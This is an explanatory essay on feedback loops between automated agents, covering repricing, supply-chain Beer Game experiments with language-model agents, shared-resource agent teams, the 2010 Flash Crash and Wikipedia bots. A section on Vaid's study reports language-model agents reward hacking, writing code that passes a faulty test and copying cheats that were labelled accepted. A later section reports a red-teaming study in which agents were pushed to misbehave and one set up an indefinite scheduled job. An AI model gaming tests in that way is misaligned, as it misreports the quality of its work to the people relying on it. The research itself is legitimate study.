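Removing an offer from the Buy Box protects most buyers, but it may not stop prices from climbing, because rivals' repricers can still read the offer and react to it. Taking the offer down breaks the loop, at least until the seller puts it back. The Dutch marketplace bol takes down offers with prices it considers too high, though sometimes only after the product has gone live, as its *Why do I sometimes see the same product at different prices* explains.

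Such checks need a reference price. Bol's systems look for prices that differ greatly from the market, which works well when one seller's price drifts away from many others. If a rare book has only two sellers and their prices are rising together, those prices may make up most of the market they are compared with. A price from another website would be a better reference, as long as that website does not match prices too.

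### Project Nessie

Amazon may have used a similar loop on purpose. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that an Amazon pricing algorithm called Project Nessie identified products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised the prices of those products, and kept the increases once the rivals had followed. Amazon rejects the allegation and says it meant the tool to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. The case is ongoing, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

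Price matching makes both accounts plausible. Suppose Amazon and a rival each match the lowest price they can find, and both charge $20. A third shop clears its stock at $12 for a day, and both match it. After the third shop sells out, they stay at $12 because each is matching the other. If Amazon briefly stops matching and returns to $20, the rival also goes back to $20, but the same move would also raise both prices from $20 to $24.

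If Amazon's account is right, pricing records should show that the algorithm mostly raised prices that had fallen unusually low, perhaps below cost, and returned them to about their earlier level. If the FTC's account is right, they should show that the algorithm also raised ordinary prices, choosing products by how reliably rivals followed its increases.

If the FTC is right, Amazon wanted the higher prices, so they would not be an accidental result of pricing algorithms interacting. If Amazon is right, unwanted low prices were common enough for it to build a tool to prevent them. That would be some of the best evidence yet that price matching goes wrong in ordinary use, though it would cover only falling prices and would not show how often the problem occurs.

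### Language-model agents on Amazon

All of the field studies above use data from before language-model agents became common in online retail. Simple rules are still the norm, but that may change quickly. On September 23, 2026, Amazon announced new features for Seller Assistant, a language-model agent for sellers on its site. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes "workflows" that run continuously, even when the seller is not logged in, and can adjust prices or restock goods. Sellers set limits on what the workflows may do, and the system keeps a record of its actions.

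Seller Assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, also now has a lasting memory of each business, including its past pricing, stock cycles and growth goals. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a new plugin lets sellers run their Amazon business from outside Amazon's seller site, by using Seller Assistant through Claude or Amazon's own assistant, Quick. The Claude version is in beta for sellers in Amazon's US stores.

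Amazon says that its Seller Assistant's capabilities have reached more than 90% of sellers worldwide and that it has hundreds of thousands of active users. Amazon had earlier reported more than 230,000 monthly users in 2025, according to *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* (Rijo, 2026). None of these figures shows how many sellers let the assistant change prices.

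It is also unclear how much human control remains. Amazon says that a person still approves actions before they happen, Rijo reports, but workflows can also respond while the seller is asleep. Both statements could be true if sellers approve a workflow in advance, or if it prepares changes for them to approve in the morning. A seller who had to approve every change could have stopped the biology book's feedback loop when the price passed $100 or $1,000, but one who approved a rule once would depend on the limits set at the start.

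Even when sellers approve each price change, their approval may offer less protection than it seems to. Amazon says sellers accept more than 90% of Seller Assistant's recommendations. This may be because the advice is good or because sellers have stopped checking it carefully. A 2% increase looks reasonable each time, but 35 in a row double the price.

No one has yet published field data on what happens when rival sellers of the same product all use these workflows. Their agents would run on the same family of models, so they might also make the same mistakes. Memory could help an agent notice that a price has been climbing for weeks, but it could also make the climb look normal or help the agent keep prices high by retaliating when rivals cut theirs.

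Amazon is in a good position to find out whether repricing workflows drive each other's prices up, because it has the workflows' records as well as the prices. It could search for products on which two workflows keep raising their prices in turn, then hold one seller's price fixed and see whether the other stops rising.

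## Experiments without prices: supply chains and teams of agents

If the book's price spiral is an example of a general type of failure, similar failures should appear where agents exchange something other than prices. Supply chains are a good place to look because researchers have watched people mismanage simulated ones for decades and can now give language models the same job. In experiments with teams of agents, the agents can also exchange information that isn't numerical.

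### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Storing a case costs 0.50 a week and owing one to a customer costs 1.00, so players want neither too much beer nor too little. They cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

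*Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes a version in which customers buy four cases of beer a week at first and eight a week from then on. Even a smaller rise, from four to five, causes trouble. Suppose every company counts the beer it has in stock and on order, subtracts what it owes, and orders enough to bring the total up to one week's supply at the rate of the latest order it received. For simplicity, assume each order reaches the next company within the week.

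| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In week 2 the retailer orders five cases to replace what it sold, and one more because its target has risen from four to five. The wholesaler cannot tell that the sixth case is a one-off, so it raises its target to six and orders eight. The increase doubles at each step, so one extra case at the till becomes 16 extra at the factory. Orders then collapse because the companies have stocked up for demand that never arrives. This growth in order swings up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

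Slower deliveries make the swings in orders worse, because each company needs a larger target stock to last until new beer arrives. With a target of two weeks' worth, the extra amount ordered triples at each step and the factory brews 85 cases in week 2. With three weeks' worth, it brews 260.

People also often forget about beer they have already ordered. Suppose a retailer is four cases short and deliveries take three weeks. If it orders four extra cases in each of those weeks, twelve will arrive when four would have been enough. John Sterman documented this habit in 1989, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). In 2006 Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed the usual business reasons for swings in orders, such as discounts and bulk orders, and told players how demand would vary, but the bullwhip effect remained. Letting players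 see each other's stock reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

The Beer Game resembles the bookselling case because each agent's output is the next one's input. But each bookseller's price affected its rival's price, which then affected its own, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely. In the game, orders travel only from the retailer towards the factory, so the four companies multiply a disturbance only four times. Deliveries create the feedback loop, because when the wholesaler runs short, the retailer receives less beer and increases its next order.

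### Cheaper than students, but unreliable

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in each of the four positions. Each agent saw its own stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer, and its own last order and delivery. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of Georgia Tech student teams who had played under the same conditions.

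In the best set-up, the agents' average cost was 80% below the students', but a few disastrous teams account for much of the students' average. These agents ran on a small Qwen model (the paper's text and tables name different versions) and were given a spending limit and a weekly report of what customers had bought.

| Who ran the chain | Cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Qwen agents with both aids, average | 652 |
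| Best student team | 696 |
| Qwen agents without aids, average | 728 |
| Median student team | 1,735 |
| GPT-5 mini agents without aids, average | 2,142 |
| Student teams, average | 3,207 |
| GPT-4o mini agents without aids, average | 7,093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B agents without aids, average | 11,743 |

The students' average already excludes one team whose cost was 208,920. The best agents still saved 62% compared with the median team. GPT-5 mini's cost was a third below the students' average but higher than the median team's.

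Costs varied widely from game to game, even with the same agents. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version 30 times with the same agents and the same customer demand. The Qwen agents without aids had an average cost of 1,585, but their worst game cost 2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, and its worst game cost 8,644. The researchers call this instability "agent bullwhip". Orders in the same week differed from run to run, and the differences grew up the chain and from week to week. The same thing happened when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

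Long and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how one agent's inconsistency can spread. Suppose one company's orders wobble at random, and each company above it orders up to a target based on a forecast. The variance of orders (their average squared distance from the mean) then grows at each step by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks' demand in the target, and λ is the weight the forecast puts on the latest order. In the example above, both are 1, so Γ is 5, and three more companies multiply the variance by at least 125. If λ is only a fifth, Γ falls to 1.44 and three more companies multiply the variance by at least 3. The formula allows negative orders, which real companies cannot place, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the swings.

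Long and colleagues asked the model for each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, which should have helped if random variation in the answers were the main problem. The runs still differed just as much, so the researchers conclude that the agents lack a sound ordering policy. Like people, the agents overreact to unfilled orders and overlook beer that they have ordered but not yet received.

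Spending limits cut average costs for every model tested with them, by between 3% and 41%. In the 25-week game, a limit of twice total customer demand lowered the Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and the cost of their worst game by 45%. The limit works much like a repricer's price ceiling, and setting either one requires someone to know roughly what level is sensible.

Further training helped more. After the Qwen agents learned by trial and error on simulated demand, their average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and their worst game cost 1,353. A single model learned from all four positions and then played each one with only local information. When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to information about the whole system's costs. But their most successful version also graded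 each decision by that company's own later costs, so learning from every position may have mattered more than knowing the total cost.

### Larger swings in MANGO Arena

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) used a similar chain in which customers buy about 12 units per period, give or take three, and an order takes three periods to arrive. Three small models and two fixed rules each ran the whole chain for 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier. The table gives the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

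| Who placed the orders | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes on each order unchanged | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Textbook rule that orders up to a target | 5.8 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

Across both conditions, the models' order variance was 7 to 25 times demand variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. The textbook rule also amplified demand strongly, so a high ratio alone does not mean a model is incompetent. The simplest rule, which only copies orders, produced the smallest swings and still filled every customer's order. That rule never rebuilds lost stock, but it worked here because demand was steady and each company started with about two periods' stock.

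Amar traces most of the models' amplification to ordering in batches. One typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The problem was the timing, since the average of 10.5 units a period was reasonable. Batching makes sense when each order carries a fixed charge, but this game has none.

The retailer's batches also explain nearly all of the swings in Luna's games without a fire. Luna's ratio was 12.7 at the retailer and 13.1 at the supplier, so the rest of the chain added almost nothing. With DeepSeek, the ratio rose more than sevenfold between the retailer and the supplier.

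Amar then repeated Luna's games with the fire, using the same demand. The factory's ratio rose 16-fold in one game, from 6.9 to 113.4, and the supplier's rose 17-fold in another, from 8.0 to 134.2. In the first set of games, the fire seemed to barely affect Luna's factory, but in the second it seemed to multiply the swings by about six. Some of the early data were also misleading because the software recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero.

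With only three demand sequences per condition, few conclusions held up in the reruns. Both models that Amar reran amplified demand more than the copying rule did, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the textbook rule did.

### Why the studies disagree

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also found amplification, but they describe their agents as far steadier than people. They ran each team 32 times, for 20 periods each time, and compared its order variance with that of human groups at two American universities.

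| Who placed the orders | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| People, first university | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, second university | 1,148 | 31 |

The medians for agents and people are close, but a few human groups ordered wildly and pushed up the human means, as a few student teams did in the comparison by Long and colleagues. Typical agents and typical people therefore behave fairly alike, and the agents did better on average because they had fewer disasters.

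This is compatible with Amar's results, because Amar compared the agents with customer demand and fixed rules, not with people. The size of the ratios also depends on how steady demand is. In the game that Jiang and colleagues used, demand was equally likely to be any whole number from zero to eight, so its variance was 6.7. The agents' median order variance was about two to three and a half times that, well below the ratios in MANGO Arena.

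Newer models can do better. Joo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and in normal weather every company's orders varied less than customer demand. But these agents also had prompts with information about how much was on order and instructions to minimize the whole chain's cost, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better models from that of better instructions. Even with steady orders, the four chains cost between 4% and 77% more than a textbook rule, mainly because the two Claude chains held more stock.

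The newer models ordered too much stock after a typhoon warning. Joo and colleagues simulated a storm that might close the port between the factory and the importer for three days. The first warning gave a 50% chance of closure. The port normally handled four units a day, so the importer's expected loss was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. In the benchmark, only the importer orders extra stock to cover this loss. Sol and the two Claude models ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock across the chain. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly.

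The warning raised the average cost of all four chains, though only the two Claude chains did worse in every run. In the Sonnet chain, when the storm turned towards the port and closed it, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled.

An agent that orders well for a single shop won't necessarily keep a supply chain stable. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model overcame common human biases when ordering for one shop but did poorly on the bullwhip effect.

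Jiang and colleagues replaced one of four agents with a stronger reasoner. When the stronger agent ran the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, it lowered that company's own cost but raised the chain's total. At the retailer it helped somewhat, probably because only the retailer sees what customers buy and can base its orders on that. Four stronger agents did better than four weaker ones. These results are less encouraging than the bookselling case, where either seller could have stopped the price rise alone by setting a sensible ceiling.

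It is also unclear what information agents should share. Jiang and colleagues found that showing every agent the others' stock and unfilled orders reduced order variance. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock data often made the swings worse, while sharing current customer demand lowered costs for all the models they tested.

### How much of the bullwhip comes from interaction?

The bullwhip effect easily passes the first two tests for an Amazon-type failure, since each order is another company's input and nobody wants the swings. The third test is whether the result disappears when agents stop reacting to each other. Researchers could check this by giving one company steady orders and reliable deliveries. Any swings that remained, such as Luna's batches, would come from that company's own behavior.

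The experiment with constant demand comes close to this for the retailer. The retailer's orders varied only modestly from run to run, while those of the companies above it varied much more. Each agent may be somewhat erratic by itself, but most of the growth in variation up the chain seems to come from interaction and to pass the test.

This pattern still differs from the drift in the book's price, because customer demand anchors the supply chain, which over-reacts to that demand after a delay. In the worked example, orders return to five a week by week 6 without any limit or intervention.

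The typhoon results have two causes. The agents first rushed to order because they had all received a warning, and they would have done so even if none of them had watched another's orders. The shortage at Sonnet's importer was an interaction failure, because it depended on the wholesaler's orders.

### When agents copy behavior

Agents can also pass on behavior to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent would therefore fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent would write code that produced the expected wrong answer.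 This cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read their teammates' previous submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the automatic checker had labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

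The agents seem to have taken the label as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

A cheat also shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, no matter how the cheat is labeled. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

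Memory helped cheating carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

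Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

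Copying does not explain all of this cheating. Only six of the 191 unplanted agents in a network, or 3%, were neighbors of the planted cheater, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first round cannot have copied it. Seeing honest teammates fail may be another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem in the networks cheated.

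Many of the experiments used a fixed record of a teammate's cheat. Agents copied it even though the teammate could not react to them, so those results fail the third test and show imitation by a single agent. But the continued growth of cheating in the networks depended on live agents copying each other. If Vaid had frozen every neighbor's code, no new cheats would have appeared for others to copy.

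That growth somewhat resembles a price spiral, but it is closer to contagion. The number of cheaters rises while each cheat stays much the same, and the spread must stop once everyone cheats. A numerical ceiling would not help, but warnings did reduce cheating. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. Vaid also suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

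### Agents that share a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that had to share something that could not satisfy everyone. In four simulated settings, it compares a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models, with teams whose members could message each other.

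| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code: value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

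In the fourth setting, groups of people shared a food order or a travel booking, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams often failed because agents did too little. With the shared computing budget, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, agents offered alternatives or later appointments instead of moving a routine booking. Clearer instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients the same day, raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's.

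In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the message by the time it committed the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

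These failures pass the first two tests, because each agent's use of the resource changes what is left for the others, and no user wants the poor result. They do not clearly pass the third. When Paliskara and colleagues removed the message channel, Opus 5's score with the computing budget fell from 30% to 7%, so those agents needed to respond to each other more. At the clinic, teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could for four of the five models. Neither comparison fully stops agents from reacting to each other, since agents without messages can still see changes in the shared resource. Most of these results look like failures to coordinate, which are closer to the case of the two swerving cars than to that of the booksellers.

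Agents can also interfere with each other by responding identically to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With no extra information, groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number.

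The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both versions and changed only how they distributed them among the groups. Sol's agents requested the option labeled A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. With different numbers, their choices were no better on average, but they clashed less within each group. The clashes came from giving similar agents the same input, so breaking a feedback loop would not have reduced them.

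## Incidents outside retail: trading algorithms, Wikipedia bots and language-model agents

Programs that trade on financial markets react to each other much faster than repricers do. Exchanges record every trade, which makes the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 one of the best documented failures of interacting programs. American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their findings on September 30, 2010, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

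### A sale that counted its own trades

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use them to bet on the whole stock market or to protect against a fall. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. News reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

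The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. It would sell less when the market was quiet, but its own sales counted toward the market's volume, as did the trades of anyone who bought its contracts and quickly resold them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* attributes the crash to a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the selling.

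Whether such a loop can run away depends on how often the contracts change hands. Suppose other business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, including the program's own sale. The total volume *V* then settles where

*V* = 10,000 + 0.09 · *m* · *V*

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Total volume per minute | Program's own sales per minute |
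|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keep growing |

Here 0.09 · *m* corresponds to the two booksellers' combined multiplier. If it is below 1, the loop speeds up the sale only to a limited extent. If it is above 1, which takes more than 11 trades per contract, selling accelerates until the program has nothing left to sell.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 and a half minutes. If it kept to 9% of trading volume, the market traded about 29,000 contracts a minute, almost five times the average of the previous three days. The feedback loop may not have caused all of that increase, because the market was already unusually volatile that afternoon.

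At least some of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and try never to hold much. They bought some of the contracts on sale and soon began to sell them, largely to one another. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program's rule counted all of those trades as a sign of a busy market, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep.

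According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the E-mini's price fell 5.1% between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28. By then, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

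The exchange had designed the pause to stop a different loop. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price drops to a level they have chosen. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. In the 2017 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the software pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

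The program making the large sale still had 40,000 contracts left at the time of the pause, more than it had sold during the fall. According to the regulators, it kept selling until about 2:51 pm, while prices were rising quickly. Its selling alone therefore can't explain the crash, since prices rose despite it once buyers had returned.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny or less, because trading firms had left placeholder offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept. A repricer's price limit fails in the same way when its owner enters it as a formality. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 pm.

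### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

In a survey that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed the day's volatility mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading.

To check this, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They picked out accounts that had traded constantly on the three days before the crash while holding very little, and labeled the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. Because they used only the earlier days to classify accounts, trading during the crash could not affect the classification.

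The records show that these traders were too small to absorb the sale, since they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. Traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares bought most of the excess contracts, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

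The high-frequency traders also behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found that the relationship stayed the same when prices fell, though it changed for slower traders whose business was also buying and quickly reselling.

This evidence indicates that high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they may have made it worse. Their programs often bought or sold the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moved. On an ordinary day, this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds. On May 6, it removed offers from a market that was already running out of them. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell sharply.

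A 2014 draft of the paper states that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version describes how holdings and prices moved together but makes no causal claim, because each affects the other. The brokerage firm Themis Trading quotes research by the economist Albert Menkveld that suggests the crash "really is the product of agent interaction". Themis presents this as a challenge to those who thought the regulators had exonerated high-frequency trading, but if the crash came from interaction, it is a mistake to single out any one group of traders.

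The Flash Crash passes the test that each agent's output is another's input, because the programs read prices and volumes that they had all helped to produce. It is less clear whether anyone intended the crash. US prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders he planned to cancel, in his case large sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But spoofers profit from small, brief price movements, and nobody has shown that Sarao or anyone else wanted the whole market to collapse.

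The regulators found that the same company had made a sale of similar size before, using a mix of manual and automated trading that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes in 2010. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the selling rule may not explain the whole difference.

Unlike the booksellers' rules, the stock market had an anchor during the crash, because plenty of investors had a view of what the companies were worth and were willing to buy at low prices. But they could not act quickly enough to stop the fall, and some of their own programs had probably withdrawn because the prices looked wrong. An anchor is therefore little use when the people or programs that supply it react more slowly than the loop runs.

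### What circuit breakers do now

Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told a Senate committee that the regulator and the exchanges were already working on automatic pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. They did not need to know what had caused the crash, and did not yet know, because a large price move triggers a pause whatever its cause.

The exchanges introduced these pauses, known as circuit breakers, in June 2010, and replaced them with a system of price bands from 2013. Shares in most large companies can't trade at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading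 stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

One of the two rules compares a share's price with its average over the last five minutes, which moves with the price. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above its current price, so the share never reaches the edge of its band, even though it loses 45% of its value in an hour. Amazon's comparison with "recent prices" may have the same weakness. The other rule uses the previous day's close, which stays fixed during trading, so it stops slow falls as well as fast ones, provided they affect the whole market.

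A pause also avoids the over-correction that slowing each program down can cause. All trading stops at once, traders can see new orders arriving, and the auction combines those orders into one price. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses because they make traders coordinate instead of racing each other.

### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Volunteers on Wikipedia run thousands of bots, programs that repair links, remove vandalism and tidy pages. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Bots were also more likely than people to revert the editor who had reverted them, and some of these exchanges continued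 for years.

The study presents the reverts as fights that the bots' creators never intended. But a revert is any edit that returns a page to an earlier version, and the count doesn't include the reason for it. Bots also make far more edits than people do, so a high number of reverts per bot doesn't mean that a large share of their edits were disputed. If the reverts were unintended fights, Wikipedia would be an excellent example of the kind of failure seen on Amazon, with bots following simple rules and wasting years of edits without a shared software fault.

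Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis later in 2017, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They read the notes that bots leave with their edits and looked up what each bot was for. The overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance, and much of it was cooperative.

Redirects show how this can happen. Suppose Wikipedia's article on kettles is titled "Kettle", and a redirect page sends anyone who looks up "Kettles" there. Editors rename the article "Tea kettle", and a bot updates the redirect to match. A year later the editors restore the old title, and another bot changes the redirect back. The redirect page is now identical to its earlier version, so the software records that one bot has reverted another. Each bot was responding to a title change made by people, not to the other bot, and each edit was correct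 when the bot made it.

This case fails the test that each agent's output is another's input. A real loop could also be mistaken for routine maintenance, because it can produce the same pair of edits. Timing and repetition help to distinguish the two. Bots in a loop repeatedly revert each other on the same page, often soon after each other's edits, while maintenance bots leave single reverts on many pages, often months apart. Geiger and Halfaker found only rare cases of genuine conflict.

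The same mistake is possible with prices. If two sellers' prices repeatedly rise and fall together, each may be following the other, or both may be following a third seller. The biology book is stronger evidence of sellers following each other because Eisen could work out the factor each seller applied to the other's price and see the two prices change in turn.

### Two language-model agents that kept replying

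*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to make six language-model agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own computers and access to a group chat. The study is often cited for a pair of agents that talked to each other for more than a week. It describes two separate episodes that are easy to confuse.

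The earlier episode was an accident. Two agents called Ash and Flux, which ran on the same model, were replying to each other. Their owner thought they were in an endless loop, panicked and shut Flux down. The researchers later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents to write more every few messages. Without that person, the conversation might have ended by itself.

The researchers then tried to create a loop deliberately. In the attempt that worked, someone other than the owner asked both agents to keep responding to each other. This is the episode that sustained itself, since no account mentions anyone prompting the agents after they started. The conversation soon left its original subject. The agents designed rules for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

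It is unclear how long this lasted. The paper reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but it describes the conversation as ongoing in one place and says the owner intervened in another. According to the project's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the exchange lasted about an hour, and then both agents ended their own scheduled jobs.

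The token count fits either duration. If a message averaged 200 tokens, the agents sent about 300 messages, which is one every 12 seconds for an hour or one every 43 minutes for nine days. The shorter figure is probably more reliable, because the website's makers used a coding agent to check the paper against the original logs. The same laboratory, Bau Lab, lists proposed corrections from this check on its *Agents of Chaos* page, which marks some of the paper's claims as contradicted by the logs. The researchers have not settled the matter, so the nine-day figure is not yet an established fact.

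The exchange needed both agents, and each one's messages were the other's input. But the person who set it up wanted a loop, so it fails the test of intention. It shows that two agents can sustain a loop, but not that they tend to start one by themselves. Two owners could accidentally create the same loop if each told an agent to answer every message promptly and end with a question. Shapira and colleagues also cite Cemri and others, who found circular exchanges in seven systems for running several agents together.

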